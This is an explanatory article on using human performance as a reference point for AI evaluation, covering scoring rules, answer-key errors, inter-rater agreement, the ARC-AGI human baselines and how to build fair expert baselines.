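# Human-level performance as a reference point for AI evaluation, and tasks with no ground-truth answer

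## Why AI systems are compared with people, and what an answer key does

Human performance is the most familiar yardstick for artificial intelligence. Developers and journalists report that an AI system diagnoses as well as doctors, or writes code better than most programmers. Such reports rest on *evaluations*, tests in which someone gives the system a set of tasks, collects its answers and scores them by a fixed rule. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. It is an *expert baseline* if those people are qualified in the field.

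Comparing AI systems with people is easiest when each task has a right answer that anyone can check. Many questions people ask AI systems have no such answer. Whether a patient should accept a risky operation depends partly on medical facts and partly on what the patient cares about, and good doctors who know the facts still give different advice.

### From tasks to a score

To create a test of physics questions, an evaluator first decides what the test should measure, then picks the questions, writes the instructions for the system, and decides whether it may search the web and how many attempts it gets. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, compares each answer with the *answer key*, the recorded answers against which the evaluator scores the test. A scoring rule then combines the grader's verdicts into one number. The most common is accuracy, the share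 of answers that the grader accepted.

The choice of scoring rule can change the score a good deal. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, four attempts at each of 116 hard physics questions. Its average score was 78.7%. The same answers score 91.4% if a question counts as solved when at least one of the four attempts succeeds.

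Suppose a company announces a score of 62%. On a true-or-false test, guessing gets 50%, so the system has covered 12 of the 50 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 24% of the distance. With four options per question, guessing gets 25%, and the same 62% covers about half the distance. On questions that call for a formula, guessing gets almost nothing. The top of the scale can also be uncertain. If the answer key contains mistakes, a flawless system will score below 100%, and 62% might be close to the best possible score.

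A score is also less certain when the test has fewer questions. On a test of fifty, 62% means 31 right answers, with a margin of sampling error of roughly 13 points either way. NIST, the US government's standards institute, fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In many cases, the statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

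Chance and the maximum score mark the two ends of the scale, but they don't show how hard the questions are. To judge that, evaluators usually need scores from other test-takers. A score of 62% is weak if specialists average 90% on the same questions, but strong if they average 45%.

### What the human reference is for

The simplest reason to test people is to make an AI system's score easier to interpret. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends human baselines for this purpose in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Baselines help a reader tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The people have to take the same test as the AI system, though, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for giving them the same instructions, response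 format and tools. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a claim of human-level performance can change with the benchmark and with the sample of people behind it.

A hospital considering an AI tool has the more practical question of whether it can replace or assist someone on staff. Published scores are a poor guide to this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes a health care organization that ran its own pilot studies of five AI tools with impressive performance results, and several did extremely badly. To judge whether a tool can replace staff, a hospital would naturally compare it with the people who now do the job, on the cases they actually see. To judge whether it can assist them, the hospital would compare people who have the tool with people who don't, which researchers call a human uplift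 study. A tool that does worse than a specialist working alone may still help a junior doctor a great deal.

Safety policies also use human ability as a reference for when AI capabilities become dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, that expert performance will often be the most informative baseline for these tests, because people commonly treat it as the threshold of high competence. Human scores are also more stable than those of the latest AI models. Some company policies define the threshold itself in terms of human work. McCaslin and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI regarded a system able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. Judging whether a model has reached that threshold requires some measure of what junior researchers do.

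More recent proposals extend the idea to systems that have exceeded human-level performance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

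### Answer keys and ground truth

An answer key is somebody's record of the right answers, and it can be wrong. *Ground truth* is the fact or outcome that makes an answer right or wrong, regardless of who is judging. People in machine learning often use "ground truth" for both things. The MIT Sloan Management Review article gives both senses: information known to be true from objective evidence, and the data that developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. Its example of such data is a set of job applicants whom somebody had to judge and label "good candidate" or "not a good candidate".

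Even in physics the key and the truth can come apart. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025. One of them concerns four stars. An observer sees the same angle between every pair of them. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. Write θ₁₄ for the angle between stars 1 and 4 as the second observer sees it, and so on for the other pairs. The question asks for

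(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄).

Motion changes the apparent angles, but by a result in relativity it does not change the ratio of (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) to (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃). For the first observer all the angles are equal, so that ratio is 1, and it must be 1 for the second observer too. The cosine of 90 degrees is 0 and the cosine of 135 degrees is −√2/2, which gives

1 − cos θ₃₄ = (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 + √2/2).

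The answer is therefore 1/(1 + √2/2), which simplifies to 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

The answer key gave −√2. Even a reader who knows no relativity can see that this is impossible, because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction can be negative. The reviewer who examined the question for Ansari and colleagues said that its writer had the correct algebraic expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, and the grader marked it wrong.

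Even with a correct key, a grading program can mark a correct answer wrong. On another problem, about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, the model gave P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program scored the answer on its form and awarded zero.

Reviewers for Ansari and colleagues examined 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which graders had rejected the model's answers. They traced the rejection to the question or answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 12. The audit raised the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%.

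That rise needs careful interpretation because the second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The reviewers had discarded the other 86 as defective, and the model had failed all 86 in an earlier run. Removing 86 failures from 202 questions would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%. The reviewers also examined only questions the model had failed, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that matched the model's answer. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had solved many of the discarded questions correctly, as with the four stars. That is a fair answer, but the corrected score still depends on the reviewers' judgement of which questions were defective.

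*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam and found similar problems. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain, in some cases because experts could not agree. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version.

### How far judges agree

Two reviewers independently labeled 196 of the 250 cases in the physics audit. They chose the same label in 140 of them, or 71%, and a third reviewer settled the rest. *Inter-rater agreement* is the extent to which judges give the same verdict on the same item. A raw percentage overstates it, because two people labeling at random will also agree some of the time.

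Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this in the same way as the 62% score above. It is the judges' agreement above chance, divided by the largest possible agreement above chance. Suppose two graders each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A accepts** | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| **Grader A rejects** | 15 | 20 | 35 |
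| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Grader A accepts 65% of the answers and grader B 75%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875 of the answers and both would reject 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, which makes 0.575 by chance. Then

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53.

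A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These graders agree on four answers in five, but their kappa is only about 0.5.

The physics reviewers showed a similar level of agreement. If each of them used the three labels in about the proportions of the final verdicts, chance agreement would be 47% and kappa roughly 0.46. This estimate is rough. It may also be too high, because the reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which could have made their verdicts more alike.

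This form of kappa is for two judges sorting answers into categories. The intraclass correlation is for numerical marks, such as points out of ten, and gives the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the judges or noise. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges, allows for missing verdicts, and can count a small difference on a scale as less of a disagreement than a large one. None of the three measures whether the judges are right, since two graders who trust the same faulty key will agree perfectly about the four stars.

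### When there is nothing to look up

The physicists had a correct answer to find. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the text of a talk the research organisation first gave in 2019, separates tasks like theirs from a harder kind. A game of Go is a *closed* task because you can tell who won by counting the territory on the board. In an *open-ended* task, part of the work is figuring out what it means to do well. Ought's example is choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery, discussed further in "How to judge advice on a risky decision". Whether a task is closed doesn't depend on the format of the answer, so the four-stars question is closed even though the system has to write out its own solution.

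For open-ended answers, evaluators usually replace the key with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that might give three points for naming the main risk and one for asking about the patient's work. An *AI judge* is a language model that grades answers using the key or rubric in place of a human grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check this automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, so the standard still comes from people.

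People have two roles in an evaluation. Their scores make up the baseline, and they also set the standard by writing the key or rubric and deciding whether the grading is sound. Physicists can safely do both for the question about the four stars, because anyone who doubts the key can redo the algebra. The surgery question has no such check. Suppose a panel of eye surgeons votes on a hundred such cases, and the evaluator uses the majority view as the key. A surgeon from outside the panel matches it in 70 cases and an AI system in 80. The system is better than the surgeon at predicting the panel's majority view, but this doesn't show whether it gives better advice. In any case where its advice was better than the panel's, it would lose a mark.

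## What "human-level" means: which people, which conditions, which statistic

A different surgeon might have matched the panel in 85 of 100 cases instead of 70, and the AI system's 80 would then fall below the human score. *Human-level* means equal to a human baseline, so the term means little until the evaluator has specified the people who took the test, the conditions they worked under, the tasks, and the statistic that turns their results into one number.

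The people might be passers-by, graduates or specialists. The conditions include the time limit, pay, number of attempts and tools. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) discuss tools using the example of a self-driving car in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Comparing the car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not tell us much, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. The choice of tasks also limits the claim, since a system that equals people on short coding exercises may still fail on a large program. The choice of statistic is easy to overlook, but it can change a human score by 40 points for the same results.

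An *expert-level* system matches an expert baseline, which can be far above what most people manage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, defines separate classes for general-purpose AI that works at average human level and general-purpose AI that performs most tasks at the level of human experts. *Human parity* means equality, so claiming it requires evidence that the gap between the system and people is small. A short test can rarely provide that evidence. *Superhuman* sometimes means only "above the baseline", but Morris and colleagues reserve it for systems that outperform every human. *Human-like* describes how a system works rather than how well it performs. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition of AGI because a system may reach the same result by a process no person would use.

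### One set of results, three human scores

Suppose three people attempt the same ten tasks.

| | Tasks 1–2 | Tasks 3–5 | Tasks 6–8 | Task 9 | Task 10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person A** | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 6 |
| **Person B** | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 6 |
| **Person C** | no | yes | yes | no | no | 6 |

Each person solves six of the ten tasks, so the mean score is 60%. Each of the first eight tasks is solved by two of the three people, so the human score is 80% if a task counts when a majority solves it. Every task is solved by at least one person, so the score is 100% if a task counts when anyone solves it.

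An AI system that scores 70% beats each of the three people, loses to their majority vote, and is 30 points behind the "human" score of 100%. All three comparisons are correct. The mean describes what to expect from one person, while the 100% only shows that someone can solve each task.

The "solved by someone" score also rises as the evaluator recruits more people, even if the newcomers are no better. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a task, the mean stays near 30% however many take part, but the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 97%. Baselines that take the best of several experts also rise with the number of experts (see "How to build a baseline from human experts").

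Now suppose the evaluator keeps only the tasks that at least two people solved, which removes tasks 9 and 10. The evaluator can then report that 100% of the tasks were solved by at least two people, and the mean rises to 67% although nobody has done anything differently.

### What 98% and 100% meant on the ARC-AGI puzzles

All of this has happened on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, so ordinary people are a reasonable comparison group.

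The human score on the ARC Prize leaderboard for the first version of ARC-AGI is 98%, which is one person's score. Two people tried the hidden puzzles and scored 97% and 98% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested a much larger group, which did worse. They gave the public puzzles to 1,729 crowd workers, about ten to a puzzle. On the harder of the two public sets, the average was 64.2% with three attempts at each puzzle and 47.8% with one. Of the puzzles in that set, 98.8% were solved by at least one person. About a quarter of the participants on that set dropped out before the end, so the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done. Scores also varied widely between people, with a third solving every puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none.

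In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another hidden set of first-version puzzles, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe this as surpassing "the nominal human baseline". The score was well above the crowd workers' average, though on different puzzles, and below both original testers' scores.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in supervised sessions. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it, or one of its parts, within two attempts. The benchmark's human score of 100% means that every puzzle used to score AI systems passed this filter. People solved 62% of what they attempted, or 66% counting only the puzzles that passed.

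Averaged puzzle by puzzle, the success rate was 75%, but that figure appears to include an easier public set intended for training. AI systems' leaderboard scores come from a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, each of which was solved by about 4.8 people on average. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says nine or ten people attempted each puzzle on average, so average human performance on the set was about 53% or lower. A system that scored 60% would have beaten the average tester but appeared to be 40 points behind a human score of 100%.

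The two-solver rule is a sensible way to weed out puzzles that are impossible or badly posed, though luck affects which puzzles pass. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still about a one-in-four chance that at least two of ten testers will. The rule also doesn't measure how well people do. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles, reports that 96% of its puzzles had at least two solvers, but the average person solved 69%. One puzzle relies on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of the six participants knew.

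### Scoring against the median player

The third version of ARC-AGI, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten or more members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter with it.

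A system has to play efficiently as well as finish. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a* actions, then, up to a cap,

level score = (*h* / *a*)².

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 12 scores 69%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalize trial and error. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can reason at length between moves, whereas people had to stop after 30 minutes at most.

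The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at launch, *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players. On April 14, 2026, the reference became the median player on each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from achieving the best action count, however well they played afterwards.

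The change can make a big difference on a single level. Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 20, 30, 45 and 80 actions. A system that takes 30 actions would have scored 44% against the second-best player, and now scores 100%. Across the whole benchmark, ARC Prize says its scoring changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

On the same day, ARC Prize raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, being slightly slow on one level kept a player's game score below 100%, however fast they were on the rest. For example, in a five-level game, a system that scores 80% on level 4 but is far faster than the baseline on the other four levels would get (1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 4 × 0.8) / 15, or 95%. Under the new cap, the four fast levels count 115% each, which raises the average to 106%, and a separate limit brings the game score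 back to 100%. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as meaning that the AI system matched or beat the median's efficiency on every level, but a system can now score 100% despite being slower than the median on one level.

Under ARC Prize's scoring rules, the median for a level covers only the players who completed it. In the game labeled bp35, 2 of 14 players finished all nine levels, so the "median human" on the last level is the slower of those two. The middle player of the fourteen completed seven levels. Those carry 28 of the 45 points available, so that player could have scored at most 62%.

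That game is one of the hardest, but players often failed to finish the others too. In ARC Prize's table of the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, so if everyone were counted, the median player would be someone who failed.

Some of those failures probably came more from a lack of effort than a lack of ability, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes and most of the pay did not depend on solving anything. Whatever the cause, a median of finishers overstates how well people perform as a group. The forum post *momom2's shortform* makes this objection, saying that ARC Prize sets human performance at 100% by definition and doesn't analyze how the average person scores. The post roughly estimates that average at 40% to 80%. But it goes too far in calling the score close to a test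 of whether a system matches the best human, because the median finisher is a good player but seldom the best one.

### Which of Astra's scores is human-level?

OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same semi-private games. The two runs used different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

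Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness, although the two models were tested under different conditions.

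OpenAI had already argued for the other set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using the example of a game called cd82. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. Of the 11 people who tried the game, 8 finished it.

People remember why they made their last move, so there is a good argument that a harness with a memory brings the model's conditions closer to theirs. ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together, because the human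 testers had no such tools.

The Provider Adapter result exceeds human level by ARC Prize's definition. Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning setting in that harness, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score barely reflects this margin because it is capped at 100%.

Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is clearly below the baseline, but it may well be about as good as a typical tester's score. The baseline is a run in which someone finishes every level at the pace of the median finisher, and most people didn't finish most of the public games. A score of 62.7% is within momom2's range for the average person and slightly above the most that the middle player could have scored on bp35. The comparison with bp35 is loose, since it is a public game and the semi-private ones are harder.

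People easily outperform the AI when the statistic is cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Neither result makes Astra human-like. It kept track of the games in a code-like shorthand of coordinates and rules that few people would think to use. ARC Prize also says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

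### The median of which population?

ARC Prize did not control for the demographics of the people who came to its test center. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, instead proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The evaluator then calculates what percentage of the sample the AI system outperforms. The paper requires this education because many real situations call for knowledge that people usually gain through schooling. The requirement also excludes a large share of the world's adults, which presumably makes the median harder to reach.

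An older scheme from the same company uses a different population. In 2023 Morris and colleagues defined these levels of performance:

| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| **Emerging** | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| **Competent** | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| **Expert** | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| **Exceptional** | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
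| **Superhuman** | better than every human |

"Skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Skilled adults make up most of the adult population when the skill is common, but only a small fraction when it is rare. Suppose one adult in twenty can program. A system as good as the median programmer is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but above the 97th percentile of all adults, because it outperforms the 95% who can't program and half of the remaining 5%. A system at the median of all adults might not be able to program at all.

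Writers on AGI sometimes treat the two populations as the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines human-level AGI as roughly "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the "Competent" level above, although that level refers to skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the "well-educated adult". A hospital choosing a tool to read X-rays would need a comparison with radiologists rather than with any of these populations.

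Percentiles also become unreliable at the top. A sample can't show that a system outperforms every human, because the best person may not be in it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Its most demanding profile uses the 99th percentile instead. On some benchmarks, human performance is no longer the upper limit, as "When the AI system knows more than its human judges" discusses.

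### When abilities are too uneven for one level

A more basic objection is that AI abilities are too uneven for a single "human level" to describe them, even with better sampling. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first human-level AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. By the time its weakest abilities reach the human median, its strongest will exceed everyone's, a combination no real person has. The unevenness can be extreme even between similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another with the same custom harness.

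Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach a given level on most tasks, not all. They hesitate to say what percentage would be enough, but they expect it to be very high. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* replaces the single overall level with a profile. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and places the system on the human distribution for each one. A system might be above the 99th percentile in memory and below the median in social cognition, and both findings would be true and useful even if the system had no overall level.

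Profiles also show that a single standard for "human-level" can be so demanding that most people would fail it. Suppose an evaluator called a system human-level only if it beat the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, a person would have a one in two chance of beating the median in each, and only one person in 1,024 would beat it in all ten. In reality, people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so more would pass, but still far fewer than half.

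The reply therefore answers the objection, although each entry in the profile is itself a claim about human level, with its own people, conditions, tasks and statistic. Performance can also be uneven within a faculty. A system could reach the median for reasoning by being excellent at logic puzzles and poor at everyday inference, and the profile would not show this unless the evaluator also reported the separate test results. A hospital that wants a system to interview patients still has to work out how a low percentile in social cognition would affect those interviews. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that the link between the faculties and real work still needs testing, and recommends trying out a system on the actual job before deploying it.

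## How to build a baseline from human experts

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system reads X-rays as well as radiologists needs scores from radiologists. An evaluator has to define the expertise required, recruit people who have it and pay them to try hard. The evaluator then decides what they may look at, how long they get and whether they may use AI, and scores their answers. A mistake at any of these steps can raise or lower the human score. Most common mistakes probably lower it, because it is easy to get less than an expert's best work, and a low human score makes the AI system look better than it is.

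### Defining and recruiting the experts

The evaluator first lists the skills that the tasks require. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming, such as writing code for a robot that assembles DNA. Its *baseliners*, the people who take the test to provide the human score, needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, as well as at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of Python programming experience. The researchers checked their resumes. The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three, excluding questions that some agents refused to answer.

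The experts were required to have only two years of Python experience, and they made programming errors as well as biological ones. The agents outperformed biologists who can program, but a specialist in laboratory automation might have scored much higher.

Expertise can also be too narrow for a broad test. For *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues collected 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers matched the questions to the experts' fields, since asking a specialist in magnets about proteins would lower the human score. They also excluded the experts who wrote the questions from the baseline, because those experts had read the papers containing the answers and would have raised the score.

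### Checking expertise without an answer key

A good record on similar cases is stronger evidence of expertise than qualifications, which show what someone has studied. An evaluator who has cases with known answers can use them to give candidates a short trial. Questions such as whether a patient should have a risky operation may have no known answers to test candidates against.

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test for this situation, building on work by the statistician William Cochran. An expert should give different judgements on cases that differ, and the same judgement when the same case comes up again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio combines the two:

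ratio = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases.

Suppose three surgeons rate the risk of an operation from 0 to 100 for three patients, and each surgeon sees every patient's file twice.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon A** | 20, 30 | 50, 60 | 80, 90 | 36 |
| **Surgeon B** | 40, 60 | 45, 65 | 50, 70 | 0.25 |
| **Surgeon C** | 80, 70 | 50, 40 | 20, 10 | 36 |

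Surgeon A's average ratings of the three patients are 25, 55 and 85, which have a variance of 900. Discrimination is this variance multiplied by the number of ratings per patient, so it is 900 × 2 = 1,800. Inconsistency is the variance between the two ratings of the same patient, averaged over patients. Surgeon A's two ratings are always 10 points apart, so inconsistency is 50, and the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is 1,800 / 50 = 36. Surgeon B hardly distinguishes the patients, and the two ratings of each patient are 20 points apart, so the ratio is 50 / 200 = 0.25. Random ratings would give a ratio of around 1.

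The ratio needs to account for both discrimination and consistency. A surgeon who rated every patient at 50 would be perfectly consistent, but the ratings would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish between patients. Random ratings might seem to distinguish between patients until the surgeon rated the same files again and gave different scores.

Surgeon C's ratings are exactly A's reversed, so C also scores 36, even though at least one of the two must be badly wrong about who is at risk. No surgeon would reverse the whole scale, but one could easily give too much weight to one measurement in every file, and that consistent mistake would raise the ratio. A low ratio is a good reason to drop a candidate, but a high one doesn't show that the candidate is right. The evaluator also has to space out the repeated files, since a surgeon who remembers the first rating will look more consistent.

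### Paying for effort

Liu and colleagues paid baseliners $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours. The 34 scored submissions and two incomplete ones took 175 hours in total, or nearly five hours each, so the pay was roughly $40 an hour. That is not much for a PhD biologist who can program, and a flat fee doesn't reward careful work. Because baseliners used almost all of the time available, the limit may also have lowered their scores. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example of stronger incentives: $200 an hour, with bonuses of up to $200 for high scores.

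On long tasks, a comparison between people and AI can depend entirely on assumptions about how hard the people tried. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has data on how often people complete tasks of different lengths. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* explains that METR plays down these success rates because participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks. Another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, used the data anyway to find the task length at which people start to succeed more often than the AI system. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 drops from the 444 billion minutes in the title to 35.9 minutes. The poster replies that the projected date for reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026, but the data clearly can't support a claim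 about any one model.

### Matching information, tools and time

Evaluators should give people and AI systems the same information about a task before it starts. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for questions about images. They tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, varying how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first. For most of the study, each question had two possible answers.

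| Time to view the image | Question shown after the image | Question shown before the image |
|---|---|---|
| **80 milliseconds** | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| **As long as they liked** | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse before seeing the question, but only 6 beat the people who read the question first and took their time. Kang and colleagues recommend this last condition as the standard because it is closest to how evaluators test the models.

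Test conditions may restrict people too much on some questions. V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%, but people in the study never averaged more than 60.6% on its questions. Some details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. Kang and colleagues advise evaluators to let people zoom in, or to state that the display limited the human score.

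A comparison under identical conditions can still be unequal, because an AI system might work faster and cost much less than a person. An alternative is to compare people and AI at the same cost. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026) estimates how performance rises with spending for each, and looks for the budget at which people become more cost-effective. Its example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

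### Whether the experts may use AI

A baseline of unaided experts shows what people can do by themselves. The evaluator has to enforce the ban on AI use, because if experts secretly use AI, their score partly reflects its ability. If the AI being evaluated is better than the experts, this makes its lead look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues monitored their baseline participants with screenshots and compared submissions with AI-generated answers.

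If professionals normally work with AI, banning it from the baseline makes the experts score below their usual standard, and the AI system looks like a better replacement than it is. The same argument applies to the driver without modern safety aids in "What "human-level" means: which people, which conditions, which statistic". An AI-aided baseline avoids this problem but soon goes out of date, because the experts' tools improve with every new model.

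Evaluators don't always make the same choice about whether human experts may use AI, which makes their results hard to compare. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) notes that METR let people use language models on one set of research tasks, whereas WeirdML's own estimates assume a researcher without AI. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same tasks count as shorter, and a model of the same ability appears weaker on METR's scale.

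Where possible, an evaluator should test experts both with and without the AI system. Suppose radiologists working alone get 70% of cases right, and the system alone gets 80%. If radiologists using the system get 88%, they are improving on its results, and the hospital has a reason to keep both. If they get 75%, they are presumably overruling the system when it is right. Comparing the system only with unaided radiologists would not distinguish these cases, because the scores would be 80% and 70% in both.

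Some researchers want tests of people working with AI to become much more common. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call these *centaur evaluations* and argue that they would steer developers towards systems that help people rather than replace them, and would directly measure whether a system is helpful and easy to understand. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, acknowledge that the race to beat human scores has produced rapid advances, but say it makes replacing people the implicit goal.

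Team results depend heavily on how well the people use the system, and each new model has to be tested with a new round of participants. Team results also can't show what a system would do with nobody involved, which some safety tests are meant to measure. The tasks may favor teams too. *CentaurEval* (2025) deliberately uses coding tasks that current models can't solve alone and that people would find very slow by hand, so it can compare one team with another but can't show how often teams are the best choice in ordinary work. METR's cost study, by contrast, measured AI working alone and, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, included only a hypothetical curve for people working with AI.

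### Scoring people and AI alike

Differences in the questions or scoring can undermine an otherwise fair comparison. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When they added published expert scores for six chemistry and biology tests, the model was ahead on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

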